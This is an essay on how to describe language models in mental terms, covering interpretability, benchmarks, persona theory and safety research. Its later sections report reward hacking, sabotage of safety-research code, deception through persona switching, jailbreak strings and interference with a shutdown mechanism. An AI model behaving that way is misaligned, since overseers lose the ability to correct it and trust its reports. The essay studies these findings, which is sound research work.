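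Vannacci (2026) objects on different grounds in *AI and the human mind*, a reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*. He argues that because nobody fully understands how the brain produces intelligent behaviour, we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation of what people do. For language models we do have an alternative, the statistical optimisation of token prediction, and he considers it sufficient. In his view, evidence for machine intelligence would have to be behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully account for.

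No machine could pass Vannacci's test for intelligence. If the mechanism includes the trained weights, it accounts for everything the model does, however clever. If it includes only the training objective, it accounts for very little, since the objective doesn't explain why a model answers one question correctly and another wrongly. The test would also exclude people if we had a complete neuroscience, because that would sufficiently explain their behaviour too. Vannacci can answer that we derive the concept of intelligence from the human case, so humans qualify whatever the mechanism. But then models are excluded because they aren't human, rather than because engineers know how they work.

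Maudlin's version is more modest and, I think most readers would agree, harder to answer.

He compares a chatbot to something that looks like an apple in a market where many people make convincing imitation fruit. A quick look is normally enough to identify an apple, but not in that market. Engineers built language models to produce human-sounding text, so such text is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person.

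Research on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe, shows how hard it is to judge a model's understanding from its behaviour. In a classic test, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the test-taker has to say what the finder believes is inside. Keller and Eisenmann review a study in which GPT-4 solved about as many newly written tests of this kind as six-year-old children. In another study, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the finder couldn't see the popcorn. He concluded that such models probably have no theory of mind. Later researchers found that many of these errors disappeared when the prompt stated that people can see inside a transparent bag, which suggests that the models lacked knowledge about bags rather than about beliefs. The models tested date from 2022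 and 2023, and newer ones may do better, but a higher score still wouldn't show how they achieved it.

### What became of "emergent abilities"

Researchers call an ability emergent when nobody specified it and smaller models lack it. The term became popular with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks where small models performed at chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. On short arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights.

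A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often came from the scoring. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets all *L* tokens right with probability *p*<sup>*L*</sup>.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right, 5 tokens | Whole answer right, 10 tokens |
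|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Accuracy per token rises steadily as models get larger, but a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers shows almost no improvement and then a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic, the improvement looked smooth. They also found that two scoring methods that give no partial credit accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

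This explained many of the jumps, but not all. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks models do no better than chance until their pretraining penalty falls below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. The same year Schaeffer and others found that multiple-choice scores remain hard to forecast partly because they depend on how much probability the model gives to the particular wrong answers offered.

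Beckmann and Queloz discuss a related case called grokking. A small network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Much later, it quite abruptly starts to get the new ones right, and measures of its internal complexity fall, as if a short rule had replaced a long list. When Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the inside of such a network in 2023, they found that the rule had been forming gradually while the test score stayed flat, so the change in the network's abilities was real but much less sudden than the jump in its score.

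The dispute has therefore narrowed. Nobody seriously denies that large models have abilities that no engineer wrote in, and Keller and Eisenmann still use "emergent" for behaviour that researchers fail to predict from the objective, data and design. The claim that abilities appear out of nowhere has not held up well. Developers can forecast fairly well how the average penalty will change as they enlarge a model, but they have more trouble forecasting its results on a particular task. Writers can fairly say "the ability emerged" to mean that nobody programmed it, as long as readers understand that people chose the data, the size of the model and the test.

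### Tracing an answer through the network

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the calculation itself in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Individual units in such a model usually respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others. The substitute only approximates the original model, so they then changed the corresponding activity in the original and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

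The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Its answer therefore depended on an intermediate step that appeared in neither the question nor the output, and was not simply stored whole. The researchers also found a shortcut that ran alongside the two steps, so the sceptics' account was partly right about this answer.

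The researchers also had the model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of that line, before the model had begun the second. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word and then find a rhyme. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they inserted a planned word of their own, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

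This removes one common reason for saying that a model "only predicts the next word", namely that it cannot prepare for anything further ahead. The update rule allows such preparation because later tokens draw on the network's activity at earlier positions, so an error in the rhyme also adjusts the weights that produced that activity. "Planning" is a reasonable name for this if it means preparing for a later word. Planning in this sense doesn't require the model to have wanted a good poem. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

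The case of addition partly supports each side. When asked for 36 + 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other found that its last digit was 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model produced a description of the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

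A critic can fairly conclude that "it explained its reasoning" was false here, because the model explained how addition is done but not how it had done the addition itself. This doesn't show that the model lacks a mind, since psychologists have known for decades that people also give confident but mistaken accounts of how they reached a decision. It does mean that a model's description of its own thinking is poor evidence for either side.

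The calculation itself is better evidence for the defenders. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and academic citations. One citation gave volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model used the feature to predict the year, 1995, a task for which a store of memorised sums would not normally help. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

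Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that models literally have understanding. They define understanding as grasping how things are connected, and distinguish between grasping a concept, a fact and a general principle. Their example of grasping a concept is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes, rather than only being active when the bridge comes up. Beckmann and Queloz also accept that models memorise passages and rely on crude rules of thumb. They recommend asking which mechanism produced a given answer instead of whether models as a class understand. Someone who thinks that understanding requires experience or a body can accept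 all these findings and still reject the definition.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample. Some interventions also worked only when the changes were unnaturally strong. The cases show that such mechanisms exist in one model, but not how often it uses them.

### Unspoken words in the "J-space"

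In July 2026 another Anthropic team published a broader claim. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal activity that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ of the network, they calculated

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>

- *h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub> is the list of numbers that the network holds at layer ℓ for the token in position *t*.
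- *h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> is the list at the last layer for the same position or a later one. The network turns this list into its probabilities for the next token.
- The ratio gives the rate at which each number at the end changes when each number at layer ℓ changes slightly.
- The average covers many positions in 1,000 varied prompts, so that it captures what the activity tends to make the model say in general.

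Applying *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> to the network's activity at one moment, and then applying the network's usual last step, gives a ranked list of words. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that a few such words can describe. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activity.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the list just before the model answered. When they swapped the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the network's full representation of various concepts into the part inside the J-space and the much larger remainder. Swapping only the J-space part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, adjusted to the same strength. That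 small effect disappeared when they stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space.

The words can be unrelated to the text the model is writing. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2. Partway through the copying, "nine" appeared on the list, followed in later layers by "seven". The output contained only the sentence about the painting.

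Defenders see this as evidence that the model produces intermediate results that neither repeat the input nor predict the next word. But the same work also supports a point critics have made since ELIZA, that fluent text doesn't show that complex reasoning took place. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently and struggled only with more complex internal reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues go further in their wording. They refer to the model's "thoughts" and compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory in neuroscience on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. They say they take no position on whether the model has experiences, and they list differences from the brain, such as the absence of the feedback loops that the theory assigns to it. McDermott could have approved of the name "J-space", because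 it carries no assumptions. "Workspace" and "thoughts" need evidence, and the experiments support them only as descriptions of what the activity does. The method also favours a verbal picture, since it looks for activity linked to single words and would miss anything the model cannot readily express in one.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses that the company invited from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and that the report changed partly in response. Such expert scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication of the experiments.

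### Whether the written steps do the work

A chain of thought often improves a model's answer. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues tested whether this is because the chain contains a sound argument.

Researchers trained small models to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a log of the steps that a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and the solution. A program could check every step, so the researchers could tell whether a model's intermediate steps were valid. Models trained on correct logs often reached the right solution through invalid steps. The researchers then trained other models on examples whose logs came from unrelated mazes. These models did about as well, and they did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

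Ibrahim and Cheng mention an older result that supports this, in which sample answers made of random tokens helped models as much as worked-out reasoning did. Perhaps the extra tokens let the network do more computation. Either way, if a model does better after producing intermediate text, that doesn't prove the text is its reasoning.

The text a model writes can still affect its answer. The maze models were small and learned to imitate logs produced by something else, whereas reinforcement learning lets a large model keep whatever text has helped it score. When researchers at Anthropic inserted mistakes into a model's chain of thought in 2023, the answer changed often on some tasks and rarely on others. The J-space results also show that a model can work out 3² − 2 without writing down any steps. "The model reasoned as follows" is therefore a safe description of what a model wrote, but using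 it to explain how the model reached its answer requires a test like the 2023 one on the task in question.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A second dispute about reasoning models is about what their training does. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They compared models before and after this training, giving each many attempts at every problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

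A hypothetical example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more mathematics, programming and visual problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. The researchers concluded that the training they studied mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, and sometimes narrowed the range they could find.

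Some researchers responded by questioning the measure, because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the correct number by luck or through faulty steps. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if the chain of thought was also correct, and the trained models still kept their lead. Others questioned the amount of training. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It learned to solve some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt.

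In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue offered a way to reconcile these results. They built artificial problems so that they could control exactly what a model's pretraining data contained. Reinforcement learning extended the model's abilities when pretraining had left room for improvement and the new problems were just beyond what the model could reliably solve. It added little when the problems were already easy or far too hard. Long training can work step by step, making rare successes common so that the model can then combine them in attempts it would almost never have made before.

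"The company taught the model to reason" can be true of one training run and "the company made existing reasoning more reliable" true of another. Which description applies depends largely on the problems developers chose and how long they trained the model. Headline scores don't show which one applies, because most report a single attempt.

### What "the model scored" leaves out

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure efficient learning. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026, so the early low score can no longer be used to argue that language models cannot handle unfamiliar puzzles.

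The rise is less clear evidence of efficient learning. By Chollet's own definition, a score counts for less if the solver has practiced a lot. A company can produce many similar puzzles and train a model on them, and outsiders usually can't tell how much of this has happened. A person who solves an ARC puzzle after seeing three examples has probably seen few others like it. The statement "The model scored 92.5%" leaves out how much the model was trained on similar puzzles.

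It can also leave out the software. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive worlds that come without instructions, so the solver has to discover the goal as well as the rules. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's input during a long task.

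Both numbers are correct. The lower one is better for comparing models, and the higher one is closer to what a customer with the same software might get. But the 37-percentage-point difference came from the surrounding software, and a sentence with "Astra" as its only subject implies that it came from the model. Lin recommends that anyone who describes a system's capabilities name the software around it, its tools and the method of choosing tokens. For example, "With OpenAI's software for managing its input, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%" is only a few words longer and credits some of the people responsible.

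A high test score usually indicates broader ability in a person, but it may not in a model. Someone who passes a medical exam can usually do many related things that the exam leaves out, because human abilities tend to come together. Ibrahim and Cheng question the habit of giving models tests written for humans, and want more tests built around how people use models and the particular ways models fail. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that success on benchmarks, even many of them, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. He points to studies in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, and to an estimate that it would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Those studies date from 2023 to 2025, so they describe weaker systems than today's. Productivity also depends on how firms reorganise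 their work, which a better model can't do for them.

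## When it is accurate to say that a model decides

Saying that a model "decided" is a claim about how it came to do one thing when it could have done another, which is different from what a benchmark score measures, namely what the model can do. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) call it technically inaccurate to talk as if generative AI were capable of deciding. Whether they are right depends on what the speaker means by "decide".

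### Three senses of "decide"

The least demanding sense is selection. A system selects when several outputs are possible and its input and workings settle which one it produces.

Goal-based choice also requires the system to represent a goal and the expected results of its possible outputs, and to produce its output because of those representations. Changing the represented goal or an expected result should then change the output.

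When people say that a colleague decided to cheat, they usually mean that the colleague made an accountable choice. The colleague knew the rule, could have followed it, can give reasons and can fairly be blamed.

A thermostat selects whether the heating is on or off by comparing the room's temperature with a set value. It contains no information about what heating does, although the set value looks like a goal. If an electrician wired it to a cooling unit by mistake, it would keep the cooling on as the room got colder.

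A traditional chess program lists its legal moves, works out the opponent's possible replies and scores the resulting positions. If it looks only one reply ahead, it plays the move *a* with the highest value of

min<sub>*b*</sub> *V*(*a*, *b*)

where *b* is the opponent's reply and *V* is the score of the position after both moves. Suppose one move leads to a score of +5 or −3, depending on the reply, and another leads to +1 or 0. The worst cases are −3 and 0, so the program plays the second move. If it had overlooked the damaging reply, it would have played the first. "The program decided against that move because it would lose a piece" can therefore be literally true as a report of goal-based choice. Nobody has to suppose that the program feels anything, and nobody blames it for a bad game.

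A language model's network assigns probabilities to possible tokens, and the surrounding software often picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, the same question will produce "no" in about four runs out of ten. "The model decided to answer no" may then describe little more than a random draw, so the rate over many runs is better evidence than a single transcript.

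Models seem to make goal-based choices in some cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku's planned rhymes influenced the words that led up to them, and some models write code that depends on what they have learned about a grader. It is much harder to show that models make accountable choices. A chatbot can give reasons, but Claude's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 did not match how it had calculated the sum.

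| | Selection | Goal-based choice | Accountable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, within the game | No |
| Language model | Yes, together with the software that picks tokens | In some tested cases | No good evidence |

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, the design stance relies on how the system is meant to work, and the intentional stance relies on the beliefs and desires the system would have as a rational agent. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves by tracing its voltages or reading its program. In practice, the player assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, works out the computer's best move, and expects it to play that move.

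The stance is justified when it predicts behaviour reliably, especially in new situations, and does so better than simpler descriptions. It helps a great deal with a chess program whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow, but it adds nothing for a thermostat, because "it believes the room is cold" predicts no more than a description of the switch.

The philosopher John Searle objected that a system can behave as if it had aims without having any. Water running downhill, for example, behaves as if it were looking for the easiest route. Dennett could answer that gravity and the shape of the ground predict the water's path at least as well, so there is no reason to take the intentional stance toward it. That would not settle the disagreement, because Dennett held that being reliably predictable from that stance is all there is to having beliefs, whereas his critics think a believer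 must also have the right kind of inner workings or experience.

An example from Dennett shows why his intentional stance cannot establish that a system chooses based on a goal. A programmer remarked that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark predicted how the program played, but no line of its code stated that aim, and the tendency came from other instructions working together. Good predictions can therefore justify saying that a system "thinks" something, but showing that it represents a goal requires other evidence, such as an experiment that changes the representation and then checks the output.

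With chatbots, it is also unclear whose beliefs the stance should describe. A base model will continue a socialist's speech as readily as a libertarian's, and no single set of beliefs fits both speakers.

### Chatbot speech as role play

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, suggested with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in *Nature* in 2023 that people treat a chatbot as something that plays a character. People could then say that the character "believes" or "wants" something, as they do with characters in a play, without claiming that the network itself has beliefs.

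Shanahan and his colleagues illustrated the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fair thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot can answer the questions and then name an object that fits its answers, but if someone reruns the final step, it may name a different object that fits equally well. In that case, it would be false to say that the chatbot "had decided on a pencil", even though every answer was consistent with a pencil. They concluded that a chatbot keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on.

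They thought chatbots could still do harm while role-playing. A chatbot playing a character can deceive someone into sending money, and one with access to email or a bank account can carry out the character's plans.

In a note published in December 2024, Shanahan wrote that his concern in his earlier work was how people use words, not what language models ultimately are. He rejected some readers' view that he was dismissing the models as mere machinery.

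One difficulty for the role-play proposal is that an actor knows the difference between the role and real life and intends to pretend, while a chatbot may have no life outside the role. If it has none, "role play" is another human metaphor. The philosopher David Chalmers raised a different objection in 2025. He argued that a model trained thoroughly into one character really has that character's dispositions and isn't just pretending, so we can attribute something like beliefs to it, which he calls quasi-beliefs. Similarly, a person who played a polite character in every conversation for years would, for most purposes, be polite. The argument depends largely on whether the character stays the same under pressure.

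### Anthropic's persona selection model

Marks and colleagues name Shanahan among their forerunners and claim no originality for the basic idea. Their persona selection model (a theory, despite its name) adds an account of what training does to the character. In this theory, some of the characters learned in pretraining start out more likely than others as the Assistant, and later training works as evidence about which of them it is. Characters that would have given the trained answer gain weight, and the rest lose it. In its strictest form, this is Bayes' rule:

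P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *c*) × P(*c*)

- *c* is a possible character for the Assistant.
- *x* is the prompt and *y* is the answer in the training example.
- P(*c*) is the weight on that character before the example.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conscientious character starts with 98% of the weight and a malicious one with 2%. Asked for ordinary code, the conscientious character would include a security flaw 1% of the time and the malicious one 50%. A single training example containing a flaw would raise the malicious character's weight to about 51%, and a second would raise it to 98%. But if the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would supply it about equally often, and the weights would barely change. Real fine-tuning is much less abrupt, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong.

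Part of the evidence from Marks and colleagues comes from surprising effects of training. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also answered that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Other evidence comes from chatbots' wording. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's chain of thought with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model named making paperclips as the goal, which is common in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training rewarded that goal. They also cite a pattern of network activity associated with the Assistant. The pattern already exists in pretrained models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

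Marks and colleagues also discuss cases where models don't behave like a human-like character. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish can make them comply with requests they would normally refuse. They explain these cases as the network's failed attempts to portray the Assistant, just as a novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but it could account for almost any unhuman behaviour, which makes the theory harder to test.

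A coin-flip test is more troubling for the theory. The researchers wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails, and stopped just before the result. The model, continuing the user's text, gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across many variants, the pretrained version usually gave each about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes, or that the network has acquired similar preferences of its own.

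They also describe how a chatbot could deceive users without any of its characters lying. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would honestly say that he didn't know. It would then be false to say that "the Assistant decided to lie", though the switching would produce the deception that the developers had rewarded.

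Marks and colleagues recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about the Assistant, because someone who understands a character's goals can predict what it will say. They do not recommend it about the network, and the network does not always write as the Assistant. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file instead of writing a poem, so its output did not show any wish to help that the Assistant may have.

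### Training on one kind of bad behaviour

The hardest test of these ideas comes from models that learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then misbehaved much more widely. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. When they then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, some of its answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. They called this emergent misalignment.

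The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance. Most answers were not misaligned, even on the questions chosen to show the effect.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used the same flawed code, but the users in the training examples requested it for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, as one would expect from the persona selection model.

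In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these fields made it misbehave broadly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini when the grader rewarded wrong answers. Because a reward contains far less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on something already present in the model.

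The researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found one especially influential feature, which they named "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Some of the reasoning models' chains of thought also included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misbehaviour of the model trained on insecure code.

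Anthropic's experiment with cheating on coding tasks, published in November 2025, was closer to the way companies train commercial models. Its researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat automatic checks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew were open to such cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of runs of one test. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

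Not all reward hacking spreads this far. Wang and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to hack rewards on real coding tasks. They found no broad misalignment, though deception and sabotage of oversight increased. It would be inaccurate, then, to write that models that cheat always turn evil.

### Changing the instructions during training

When the Anthropic researchers wrote training prompts that openly allowed cheating, the model still cheated in nearly every case, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Anthropic has compared this with the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

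Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied this technique in a simpler setting. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts had no added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish" and the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English, though often still in capitals.

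They got a stranger result with emergent misalignment. When they trained a model on bad examples under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", it behaved much better once they removed the instruction. An instruction saying that the assistant's code often contained subtle errors also worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors did not.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the model reads malice into the training examples, and that the instruction explains the malice away. They also give an explanation based on training pressure. Under the usual −log *p* penalty, the pressure on the network to raise a token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flawed line of code has a probability of 0.01 under the usual prompt and 0.90 under an instruction that mentions flawed code. The pressure falls from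 0.99 to 0.10. Because the instruction already makes the flaw likely, training puts less pressure on the network to change its behavior elsewhere.

One of their experiments supports this explanation. They first taught a small model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on those associations had not worked as inoculation before this training, but they did afterwards.

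*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is a problem for the account based on character. It trained a model on synthetic documents until, by four different tests, the model believed that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model kept expressing this belief in debate and under adversarial prompts. If cheating leads to broad misbehaviour because a model takes it as a sign of bad character, this belief should have prevented the misbehaviour. It did not, although changing the training prompts did. As the title suggests, the belief may have been too shallow to affect what the model learned from its own cheating. Even so, a person who sincerely thought an act was innocent would not normally become wicked by doing it, so the human analogy led to the wrong prediction here.

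### Did a mechanistic account predict this?

Nobody derived emergent misalignment from the update rule before Betley and colleagues found it. But the persona account also became prominent only after that result, and it could have explained the opposite result. Careless programmers write far more insecure code than malicious ones, so if the fine-tuned model had become sloppy but stayed friendly, a defender of the persona account could have said that the model had inferred a careless author.

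A good reply to this is that the training examples do not look like ordinary carelessness, since the model filled in only a few missing lines and those lines always contained a flaw. But Tan and colleagues found that training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused some misalignment. One can imagine a contrary character who has both traits, but few people would have predicted this result from the training examples.

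Mechanistic work has since produced predictions of its own. Wang and colleagues could sometimes detect the toxic persona feature before their tests of the model's answers showed any misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Predicting a known effect is easier than foreseeing a new one, but these predictions are more specific than the prediction that a malicious character will behave maliciously.

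Nadaf compares two explanations of why fine-tuning on bad examples of a narrow task can make a model misaligned more broadly. On the inference account, the examples are evidence about who wrote them, and the model revises its picture of the author across all subjects. On the accumulation account, the changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too. To find the model's picture of the author, Nadaf had a 14-billion-weight Qwen model process the same answer with the speaker described as reckless and then as careful. The difference in internal activity formed a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

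This supports the inference account, but with two important reservations. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the intervention may have prevented learning more generally. And in free-form answers, the control with the security course did not reduce this model's misalignment, which was 4.5–8.0% with the educational framing and 1.8–5.2% without it. The effect of framing seen in GPT-4o does not hold for every model.

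Two other studies complicate the idea of a simple change of character. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the relevant features to web texts about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those texts did not reliably make them misbehave, but fine-tuning them on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did. This may be because a model learns little about the Assistant from a story about somebody else. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may damage a network's ability to keep different characters apart, as well as shifting the Assistant towards a darker one.

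The intentional description has helped researchers choose experiments and find an easy remedy that often works. Internal measurements have predicted the strength of the effect more accurately.

### Weatherby's objection

Leif Weatherby, a professor at New York University, thinks the whole argument rests on a mistake. According to the newsletter Robots for the Rest of Us, he argues in his book *Language Machines* that language models produce language without having minds or intentions, so language requires neither. If he is right, there is no point in debating whether a model is human-like, how ethical it is or how much it wants to escape human control.

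The objection applies both to people who infer a mind from fluent text and to critics who hold that text without an intention behind it is not really language. It is most persuasive when applied to chatbots' own wording. When a chatbot writes "I need to define the scope of the topic" before answering, the "I" and the verb are standard English phrasing, and the sentence would read the same whether or not anything had a need.

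A defender of mental words can reply that Weatherby assumes what is in dispute, that models have no intentions. Even if language doesn't require intentions, a particular speaker may still have them, just as people who make small talk without a plan may plan at other times. The reply matters most for agents, whose output includes commands that software carries out. We can't determine from a theory of language alone whether an agent's actions depend on a represented goal, because that is a question about what the agent will do when circumstances change.

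### Chimpanzees, scheming and shutdown

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, made a more cautious criticism in 2025. They compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Herbert Terrace's team taught signs to a chimpanzee named Nim and at first believed he was combining them into sentences. When they studied the video recordings, they found that Nim was often repeating signs his teachers had just made.

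Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the research on scheming: it relies on striking anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and readily attributes human traits to models. They want better evidence before researchers use the word, though they do not claim that models could never scheme.

The comparison is fair for studies that rely on a few memorable transcripts, but it applies less to the experiments on narrow training, which had controls. Researchers can train copies of a model on nearly identical data and compare the results, which was impossible with Nim. The remaining weakness of these experiments is their scoring, which usually relies on another language model to judge which answers are misaligned.

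A dispute about shutdown shows how an experimental control can change the interpretation of a result. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, reported that OpenAI's o3 had interfered with a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. News reports said the model had refused to be turned off, wording that suggests a wish to survive.

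Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined the prompt, which had told the model to finish a series of tasks and also to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When they clarified that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. The researchers concluded that the models had probably been resolving the ambiguity in favour of finishing the task.

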